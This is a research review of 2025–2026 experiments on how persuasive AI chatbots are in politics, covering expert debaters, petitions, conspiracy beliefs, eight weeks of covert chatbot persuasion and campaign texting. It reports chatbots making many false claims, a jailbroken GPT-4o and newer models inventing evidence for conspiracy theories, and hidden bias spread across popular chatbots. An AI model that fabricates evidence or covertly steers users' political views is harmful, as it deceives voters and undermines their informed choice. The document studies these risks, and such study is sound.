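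Lin and colleagues compared 27 rhetorical strategies in the conversations and found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. Some of the supposed facts were false, and chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots persuaded equally well with true and false statements.

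It is unfair to canvassers to compare the four-point shift that Lin and colleagues found in the last two months of a presidential race with Kalla and Broockman's estimate that campaign contact at that stage persuades one voter in 800. Lin and colleagues measured the shift immediately after the conversation, and surveys taken immediately after early campaign contact also found shifts of three to six percentage points, which mostly faded before the election. The lasting effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found were on opinions about policies. Opinions of Trump and Harris may well return to their old level faster, because voters hear about the candidates every day.

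### Comparisons with human persuaders

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots and adverts in the same experiment, because comparing them across studies with different participants, subjects and questions is risky. They recruited 12,988 people through Prolific in August 2025. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing in favour, talked to a chatbot that did the same, or watched something unrelated.

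The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Chatbots arguing against raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour shifted opinion by 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the human video on the minimum wage with a blank page, so the researchers took an estimate of the human effect from their own earlier experiment. Adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, it was 5.9 points.

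These figures are changes in the share of people who took a side, so they are easier to convert into a persuasion rate than shifts on a scale. If 40 percent of participants would have favoured the lower fees anyway, the chatbots persuaded 34 percent of the rest (0.203/0.6), and the video persuaded 22 percent. The video lasted under a minute, yet its rate exceeds most estimates for partisan news channels that people watched for years. Participants who have to watch a video about a fairly unfamiliar policy and answer a question about it immediately afterwards are evidently very easy to persuade, whoever makes the argument.

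The chatbots also had much more time. A speaker gets through perhaps 75 to 150 words in 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot wrote 614 words. The results may therefore reflect the value of a longer argument more than who is better at arguing. The video may even have been more effective per minute of the audience's attention, which matters because attention is what campaigns find hardest to buy.

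Chen and colleagues also tested Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use facts and evidence, word for word. It reduced the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The other three models did slightly better with it, but the gains could be due to chance. So the advice to fill a conversation with facts applies less widely than the British study suggests. Some newer models may already supply plenty of evidence unprompted, so asking for more might only make them tedious.

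Older comparisons of AI with human persuaders found no clear difference in persuasiveness. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a range from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point. The studies compared AI messages with human messages rather than with no message, so the small difference doesn't mean that AI failed to persuade.

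The average combines very different comparisons. The AI models ranged from the long-outdated GPT-3 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons involved a single written message. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that AI compared better with humans in conversation. But that result comes from a statistical model with five explanatory factors and only 12 data points, and the same model ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4. They warn that it may be overfitted, and the warning seems fully justified. The meta-analysis is best read as a record of the evidence before mid-2025.

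### AI on the telephone

Almost all of this research uses text, but Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University had an AI system phone about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. Participants first answered three questions on each of two subjects, spending on national defence and spending on aid to the poor (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*). The researchers then randomly assigned which subject each participant would discuss and whether the caller sounded like a man or a woman.

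*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, adds that GPT-4o supplied the words and 14 synthetic voices spoke them. In calls of two or three minutes, the system asked for the participant's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite side. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI. On average, their views moved towards the caller's position, more on defence than on aid to the poor.

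The voice's gender made no overall difference. This finding is useful because software can change the voice while keeping the way of arguing the same, which people can't do. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's summary of an earlier version, reports that female voices did worse when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but this comes from an exploratory comparison of subgroups and needs repeating. Women who took the calls changed their minds more than men did. Other differences between the men and women might explain this, because the researchers could not assign listeners a gender.

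The study matters to the wider argument mainly because AI still persuaded people when the conversation moved from a chat window to a short phone call. Campaigns already phone voters, and a system that makes thousands of calls at once needs no volunteers. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas people who get an unsolicited call from a synthetic voice can hang up.

### Has persuasive skill reached a ceiling?

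Before the large British study, Hackenburg, Tappin and others compared political messages written by 24 models, which are now two or more generations old. They showed each participant only one message and found diminishing returns to model size. The result suggested that there is a limit to how persuasive a fixed message of a few hundred words can be, however capable the writer. Chen and colleagues note that the best models in the experiment were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024 or earlier.

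Persuasion through conversation seems to have more room to improve as computing power grows. In the later study, persuasiveness rose steadily with each tenfold increase in computing power, and a curve that could level off did not predict the results any better than a straight line. Returns still diminished, because each equal gain required ten times as much computing power as the last. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, doubling the effect from 10.6 to 21.2 points through scale alone would take more than four million times the computing power.

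Post-training is a much cheaper way to make models more persuasive, as GPT-4o's update showed. Chen and colleagues also see progress between model generations. Their earlier experiment in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, but all four models they tested in August 2025 were more persuasive than the human video. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive and Grok 4 generally the least, though only about four percentage points separated best from worst. In November 2025 they tested another four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 6,157 people, and Claude again outperformed Grok. All of these models are now at least a year old.

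Part of the improvement may come from saying more in the same time. Chatbots typically wrote 757 words per conversation in the November experiment, up from 614 in August, while participants typed 68 words in both. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that trained human experts could match an AI once it had to write at human speed and length. AI's skill per sentence may therefore already be close to its limit, with its remaining advantage coming from the quantity of relevant material. That advantage is limited too, because people read roughly 240 words a minute and a chatbot gains nothing by writing faster than they can read.

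### Paid attention and missing opponents

Participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. The people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Anyone who rates a statement, hears nine minutes of argument for it and then rates it again can also guess the purpose. Some may raise their rating out of politeness, while others may keep it the same to look consistent.

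Demand effects could inflate the overall effect considerably, but they matter less for comparisons between chatbots, since people talking to the old and new GPT-4o felt much the same pressure. The results from a month later can be used as a rough check. If politeness explained the whole decline over that month, the real effect of a GPT-4o conversation would be three to four points instead of nine. This is a cautious estimate, because some of the decline must be ordinary forgetting, and it is still larger than the immediate effect of a typical campaign advert.

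A bigger problem is that participants were paid. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion measures opinions after forced exposure and doesn't consider whether people accept such outreach as legitimate. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants stayed longer than they had to, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but they had already agreed to take a paid survey. If a campaign offered everyone a conversation that moved opinions by nine points and 2% accepted, average opinion would move by 0.18 points. Those who accepted would probably also be more interested in politics than most people and harder to persuade.

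The chatbots in these experiments also faced no opponent, whereas in a real contest the other side could deploy its own. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots could move people towards either candidate, so two of equal skill might largely cancel out, as Skaperdas and Vaidya's model predicts. A second chatbot could also point out the first one's errors in seconds, though neither effect would occur unless the listener consulted both. In the most persuasive British conversations, nearly seven of the 22 or so claims were inaccurate.

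Finally, a shift on an opinion scale affects an election only if it changes a voter's decision. Suppose that one voter in ten is close to undecided, with ratings spread evenly between 40 and 60, and everyone else is far from the middle. A four-point shift then moves two voters in a hundred across the midpoint of 50. If 40 percent of the shift remains a month later, as it did for policy issues, about one in 125 of those who had the conversation would still vote differently. That would be somewhat better than Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic estimate for ordinary campaign contact, which is one in 175.

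## Experiments on AI against expert persuaders, on actions and on false beliefs

A chatbot only as persuasive as an ordinary canvasser would still make canvassing far cheaper. One more persuasive than the best human advocates would also give its owner an advantage that a rival could not match by hiring people. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's contest model, votes shift because of this kind of unequal access.

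### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

For *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

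The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. There were also 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in the job. Another 87 persuaders were the best performers in a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people. The effects below are measured in points on the opinion scale.

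| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but their improvement of one point could be due to chance. (The last lead in the table comes from a comparison within that experiment. Calculated in the same way, AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points.)

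No individual human matched the AI's average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, calculated with a method that pulls extreme results towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16. Humans also differed little from one another, so a campaign without AI could not do much better by searching for a more gifted writer.

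### How much of the advantage is typing speed?

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a range from −1.7 to 1.6.

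The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. People who talked to the slower AI mainly gave lower ratings for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, while their enjoyment fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness.

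The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's conversation, an increase of 54 percent, so a coached debater must have made only four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as the debaters. Evidently the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average, or they did something else that isn't measured by counting claims. The limits on the AI also changed the length of messages, the wait between them and the number of claims at the same time, and people may lose interest in anyone who takes a minute and a half to answer.

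This advantage has little room to grow because listeners can read only so fast. If all 4.2 points the AI lost under the limits came from making 12 claims instead of 37, and each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, then a doubling is worth about 2.6 points. But six replies of 294 words already take over seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a listener who read for the full 14 minutes could take in only about twice as much.

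The result also depends on the persuaders having to type. Fifty-four words in 95 seconds is 34 words a minute, about a quarter of speaking speed. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared answer, and a debater on a stage or a canvasser on a doorstep would talk about as fast as a machine that had to speak aloud. The experiments show that AI beats experts at live typed chat between strangers, but they are weak evidence that it would beat a preacher who knows his congregation, or the local leaders who recruited killers face to face in Rwanda.

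Knowing that they are talking to an AI could make people easier to persuade outside such an experiment. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person, while others knew it was an AI. Those who knew argued back less and changed their minds more. People tend to think a machine's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. If the same happens in politics, telling people they are talking to an AI might not protect them. It may not happen there, however, because few people care as much about when to exercise as they do about immigration.

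Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The earlier British study had found that around 40 percent of the effect remained after one month. If opinions had kept losing 60 percent of the remaining shift every month, nothing measurable would be left after ten months. A small part of the change therefore seems to last, and politeness towards the researchers would not easily explain that.

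### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants talked for about ten minutes with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the AI was just over three times as effective. The estimate for the canvassers ranges from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so this ratio is very uncertain, but the difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable.

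These are small sums, and the participants had only just received the money. AppcoUK's own campaigns for the charity had brought in an average of about £36 per donor. When the researchers offered participants another £1 some months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave, whoever had conducted it.

### Signing petitions

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. A chatbot tried to get each person to sign a real petition without revealing its aim. The petitions came from established organisations and covered subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from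 the organisation.

A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject. The conversation also made people more likely to direct money to the organisation behind the petition.

Most surprisingly, the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the correlation between their effects on support for the petition and on signing it was 0.05. Among the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, so they do not show that a person's opinions and actions are unrelated. They are also imprecise because each experiment compared so few versions. By the standard formula,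 either result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5.

The comparison of instructions is more convincing. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue increased its effect on support for the petition to 0.20 standard deviations, from 0.07 with other instructions, but made almost no difference to whether people signed. In the second experiment, the same instruction had the smallest effect on signing of all eight strategies, at 16.2 points. The effect was 21.2 points when the AI got people to plan when and how they would act, and 23.7 when it could combine all the strategies. Much of what researchers know about persuasive AI, including that it persuades better when it packs a conversation with claims, may therefore apply only to opinions.

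Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did. This is probably the study's most important finding for political instability. VK's effect on protest in Russia seems to have come from people who were already angry, so an AI that changed nobody's mind could still matter if it got sympathisers to act.

### From a petition to a protest

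Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, while a demonstration may take a day and end in arrest, and people can die in a revolt. The only task in the petition study that required some effort gives a hint of how well persuasion works when actions demand more of people. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, and even that result was no longer significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

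The same push could have a proportionally larger effect on a rarer act. Suppose, as an invented baseline, that 20 percent of people would sign without the AI and about 33 percent with it, and that willingness to act follows a bell curve. The conversation has then moved people by 0.4 standard deviations. The same shift would raise the share willing to do something rarer from 1 percent to 2.7 percent, or from one person in 10,000 to between four and five. No ordinary experiment would detect changes this small in percentage points, even though the number of people willing to take the rarest step would have more than quadrupled.

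That calculation almost certainly overstates the AI's effect, because it assumes that a conversation about risking arrest works as well as one about giving an email address. The clicking task is evidence against that assumption, and Chmel and colleagues found that months of videos from trusted creators did not increase attendance at protests. People can also sign a petition alone, whereas joining a revolt depends on what others do, as in Granovetter's model. An AI talking privately to one person can claim that thousands of others are ready to join but can't show them a crowd. No experiment has tested whether people would believe that claim.

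### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

If true arguments persuade better than false ones, cheap persuasion should on balance leave people better informed. In an encouraging early experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 percent and was still lower two months later. According to the US civil rights organisation ADL, later work attributed the effect mainly to the facts the AI supplied, and also found it when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

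The journal *Science* has since attached a warning to the 2024 paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. The researchers report that the corrected results are much the same, and *Science* was evaluating them when it published the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two independent experiments, so there is little reason to think it was an artefact.

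But an AI can argue for a conspiracy theory too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it, and in three of the four experiments it was allowed to invent evidence. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, gave similar results, although a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

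One participant in the second experiment was 49 percent confident that the government spread chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. A second conversation, in which another copy of the model corrected the false claims, lowered it to 10 percent.

That case is extreme, but corrections generally worked. In the first experiment they lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The recovery was still incomplete, because people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about six points lower than those whom the AI had first misled. In the second experiment the gap was nearly ten points. Part of the gap may arise because the correction dealt only with the false claims, while the AI in the other group attacked the whole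 theory. Unlike a propagandist, the researchers also admitted the deception immediately and required everyone to go through the correction.

Arguing for the truth did produce large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. But people seem unable to spot false claims as they read. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the reader's sense that the persuader had lied.

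### Limiting an AI to accurate claims

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect in favour of the theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. In roughly 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not do so and often argued against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Excluding these conversations, the effect in favour was still nearly eight points. So a little over half of the reduction came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from the conversations where the model did not promote the theory.

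The remaining effect came mostly from true statements that gave a misleading impression, so checking each claim separately will not reveal the problem. For example, an AI can mention a real government secret from the 1960s and leave the listener to draw the wrong conclusion about the present.

Developers can build in such limits, but not all of them had. The fourth experiment used four newer models with their standard safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite the instruction, and lowered belief by 14 points. About 41 percent of the claims Claude made for the theories were false, compared with 82 percent for Grok and 89 percent for Gemini. The most persuasive of the three thus had the smallest share of false claims, as expected from the large British study.

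These safeguards protect people only from those who use the model as its developer released it. The jailbroken GPT-4o in the first experiment shows that little protection remains once someone with access to a model's training removes the safeguards, and any government or party that runs its own model could remove them too.

### What people would share

A false belief is unlikely to start a panic if people keep it to themselves. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, private belief rose by over 20 points, but the proportion who would share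 a supportive post rose by less than nine, an increase that could be due to chance. When the models followed instructions, arguing against a theory affected posts about three times as much as arguing for it.

This asymmetry probably arises because people hesitate to look foolish in public. Whatever its cause, it would slow the spread of a false rumour from people an AI had convinced to everyone else. But the posts were imaginary, and a closed group of fellow believers may reward someone for a claim that would embarrass them in front of colleagues.

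The experiments also included only people whose belief was between 25 and 75 on the scale. This left out committed believers, who are more likely to post and perhaps to act. A persecution like the witch trials may need only a few such believers in office.

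## AI persuasion outside paid studies

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to talk about politics with a chatbot. In ordinary life, people open a chatbot to plan a meal or fix a spreadsheet, and politics comes up only if they raise it. Anyone who wants to influence them through a chatbot must either control the one they already use or get them to talk to a new one.

### An eight-week field experiment

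Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much someone could gain by controlling the chatbot. He randomly assigned 3,160 people, who all used a chatbot for eight weeks, to three groups. One group's chatbot was built to argue quietly against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and each person in one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind.

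Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the stealth persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is nine points on a 0–100 scale, about as much as GPT-4o achieved in the British survey experiment. These people could therefore change their minds about this policy, so stubbornness can't explain why stealth did so little, and chance probably can't either. With about 1,050 people in each group and a typical adjustment for their starting opinions, the 95 percent range for stealth's effect would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.09 standard deviations. Stealth may have had no effect, and it probably had no more than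 a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

The reason stealth failed is less clear. The average shift depends on both how often the policy came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. If the policy came up for only one participant in 11, and the chatbot moved those people as far as the open conversation did, the average shift would be 0.033 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. If it came up for nearly everyone, stealthy arguments must be very weak. The second explanation would be more reassuring, because a subject that seldom comes up in an ordinary month may come up constantly before a referendum or during a financial panic.

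The open conversation also had the advantage of coming at the end. If a shift in opinion fades by 60 percent each month, as it did in the British study, an argument from the first week would have kept only about a fifth of its effect by the last week. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose would also struggle to fit two dozen claims about tariffs into an answer about the price of a washing machine.

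Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a campaign or a foreign government that has to find an audience. The argument is less reassuring about a company that already has an audience, because even a very small effect on each person adds up across most of a population.

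### The cost of reaching a voter

Campaigns that have to find an audience need to know how much reaching one costs. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which Kalla co-wrote, divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it.

The chatbots of early 2025 were no better than a person on video at getting people to accept an argument. In an experiment with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. It raised support for this and two related policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, while a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained. It made no difference whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or an AI.

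Any advantage for AI therefore had to come from a lower cost of reaching people. The paper's estimates for a chatbot are $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

Newer models have probably widened the gap. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from August 2025, the chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as a campaign video on college fees. If that advantage carried over to votes, the price per voter would fall from $48 to about $32. But that price is only useful if a campaign can reach enough voters at it, and the 2025 paper found traditional methods much easier to scale up. A campaign can buy another million television viewers in an afternoon, but it has no comparable way to get another million people to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

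### Reach, effect and persistence

The effect of a chatbot campaign on a whole electorate is roughly

overall shift = r × d × s

where r is the share of voters who have the conversation, d is the immediate shift in vote choice among them, and s is the share of that shift that lasts until election day. If 5 percent of voters take part, the shift is four percentage points and 40 percent of it lasts, the overall shift is 0.05 × 4 × 0.4, or 0.08 percentage points. That is one voter in 1,250. In a state where six million people vote it comes to 4,800 votes, which matters only in a very close race.

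Four percentage points is a generous value for d. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters' preferences by 3.9 points, but that might change only two votes in a hundred. The overall shift would then be 0.04 percentage points.

Estimates of s vary with the subject and the delay. In the experiments on candidates, about a third of the shift persisted some weeks later, according to PsyPost. For opinions on policy, the share that persisted was 36 to 42 percent after one month in work by Hackenburg and colleagues, 57 percent after five weeks in the American experiment on college fees, and about 15 percent after five to ten months in the contest between AI and expert persuaders. With r and d unchanged, that range gives an overall shift of 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points.

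Reach is the hardest of the three to guess and makes the most difference. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) that summarises a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. At that rate, r is 0.9 percent and the overall shift is about 0.015 percentage points, or one voter in 7,000.

By the same formula, with d at four points and s at 40 percent, a campaign would need conversations with 62.5 percent of all voters to produce a larger shift of one percentage point. Recent US midterm elections have drawn roughly 110 million voters, so the campaign would need about 69 million conversations. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates a cost of $2.39 per conversation, or $164 million in total, which a national party could afford. But no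 recruitment website has close to 69 million members, and most people would decline.

A biased general-purpose chatbot would not have this problem. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The table compares two campaign chatbots with a hypothetical case in which every popular chatbot had the same hidden bias and worked as well as Kalla's.

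| Route | Voters reached | Immediate shift | Share that lasts | Overall shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot, 5% take part | 5% | 4 pp | 40% | 0.08 pp |
| Campaign chatbot, 73 in 8,000 take part | 0.9% | 4 pp | 40% | 0.015 pp |
| Hidden bias in all popular chatbots | 50% | 1 pp | 100% | 0.5 pp |

Kalla measured the one-point shift across everyone in the group at the end of eight weeks, so it already accounts for fading and for users who never mentioned the policy. The weakest form of persuasion therefore has the largest total effect, about six times that of the more successful campaign chatbot.

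The last row is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The one-point shift concerned an economic policy and might be a chance result, and an opinion about one policy rarely decides a vote. Competing companies would also have to share the bias, which a government could arrange if it controlled all the chatbots in its country.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first national test of these tools by ordinary campaigns. A survey that summer found that 87 percent of campaigns and strategists used AI, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that they gained little from it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans, who did about 90 percent of that spending, lost badly, and campaigners themselves conceded that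 the adverts weren't very effective.

Tadepalli uses the polls to argue that AI messages did not change many minds. Republicans sent most of the messages, so a large effect should have produced a late swing towards the party that the polls partly missed. Republicans would then have done better than their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a very large effect but almost no evidence about a small one. Suppose polling errors in such races follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points. If AI adverts had added an undetected ten points to the Republican side, a four-point miss in the Democrats' favour would be about 22,000 times less likely than if the adverts had done nothing. If they had added one point, the same miss would be 0.6 times as likely, and if they had added a tenth of a point, 0.96 times.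 Anyone who thought before the election that AI might be worth a point or less has little reason to change their mind.

There was also little reason to expect an effect of more than about a point. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimated that television advertising gained six votes per $1,000. At that rate, the Republicans' net advantage of about $150 million in AI adverts would have gained them 900,000 votes, or 0.8 percent of 110 million. Some of those voters would have told pollsters their new preference before election day, so the polls would have missed only part of the effect.

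Comparing parties' spending with their election results is also as unreliable as comparing firms' advertising budgets with their sales. A party that expects a bad year may be more willing to try something cheap and new, such as AI adverts, so a later loss would not show that the adverts caused it.

The midterm adverts provide very little evidence about conversational AI, because software made the pictures or the script but did not argue with the viewer, who saw one more fixed advert among many. In survey experiments before AI, such adverts moved voters by about a point, and there was little reason to expect cheaper production to change this.

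### Chatbots that text voters

Campaigns also tried conversational AI by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns load these systems with approved material and instruct them in how to engage voters. The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about, and in some cases try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used them although he calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has proposed blocking data centres that local people don't want. He described the chatbots mainly as a way to make voters feel listened to.

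In one campaign, only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli treats both figures as disappointing, and the reply rate certainly is. If everyone who replied had been persuaded as much as participants in the experiments, and 40 percent of the effect had lasted, the campaign would have changed one vote for every 3,700 people it texted.

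The second is harder to interpret. An hour is long compared with the experiments, which produced their effects in under ten minutes. But people answer texts between other tasks, so an hour-long conversation may contain only four or five messages. Someone who left after 15 minutes might have read just as much.

Whether texting is good value depends mainly on how many of the people who reply have a real conversation. At an invented price of three cents per text and a reply rate of 1.7 percent, each reply would cost about $1.76. If every reply led to a conversation that moved votes by five percentage points, the campaign would pay about $35 per persuaded voter, a third of the price of traditional methods. If only the 15 percent or so who stayed for an hour had a real conversation, it would pay about $235 per persuaded voter. It would take a randomised trial with real voters, rather than one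 campaign's figures, to show which estimate is closer.

Simon (2026), a researcher at Oxford, would expect low reply rates. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He considers it harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view the person already holds. The 73 volunteers out of 8,000 support his point about attention, as does the contrast between Kalla's two results, at least if the policy seldom came up.

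There is less evidence for his second obstacle. In the survey experiments, people who disagreed with the AI changed their views more than average, though partly because they started further from its position. Fixed loyalties limited persuasion mainly when people were choosing between famous candidates.

The attention argument also assumes that the persuader has to go looking for the listener. Some voters now go looking for the chatbot.

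### Chatbots as voting advisers

According to the Pew survey, about 42 percent of chatbot users, or roughly a fifth of American adults, ask chatbots for information. Some of their questions concern elections, and McQue reports that chatbots sometimes answer by recommending candidates. Voters who ask these questions have chosen the subject and want an answer, so nobody has to pay for their attention. They are more like participants in a survey experiment than people who get an unexpected text.

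At present, chatbots often make mistakes when they answer questions about elections. McQue describes a test of seven chatbots in October 2026 in which 14 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. When a reporter for Marketplace asked ChatGPT about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot, it described an old bond measure that had also been called Proposition 4. During an election in Scotland, a chatbot invented a candidate and matched a voter's address to the wrong district. Many errors like these in a close and bitter election could give the loser a grievance, even though they don't win anyone over to a cause.

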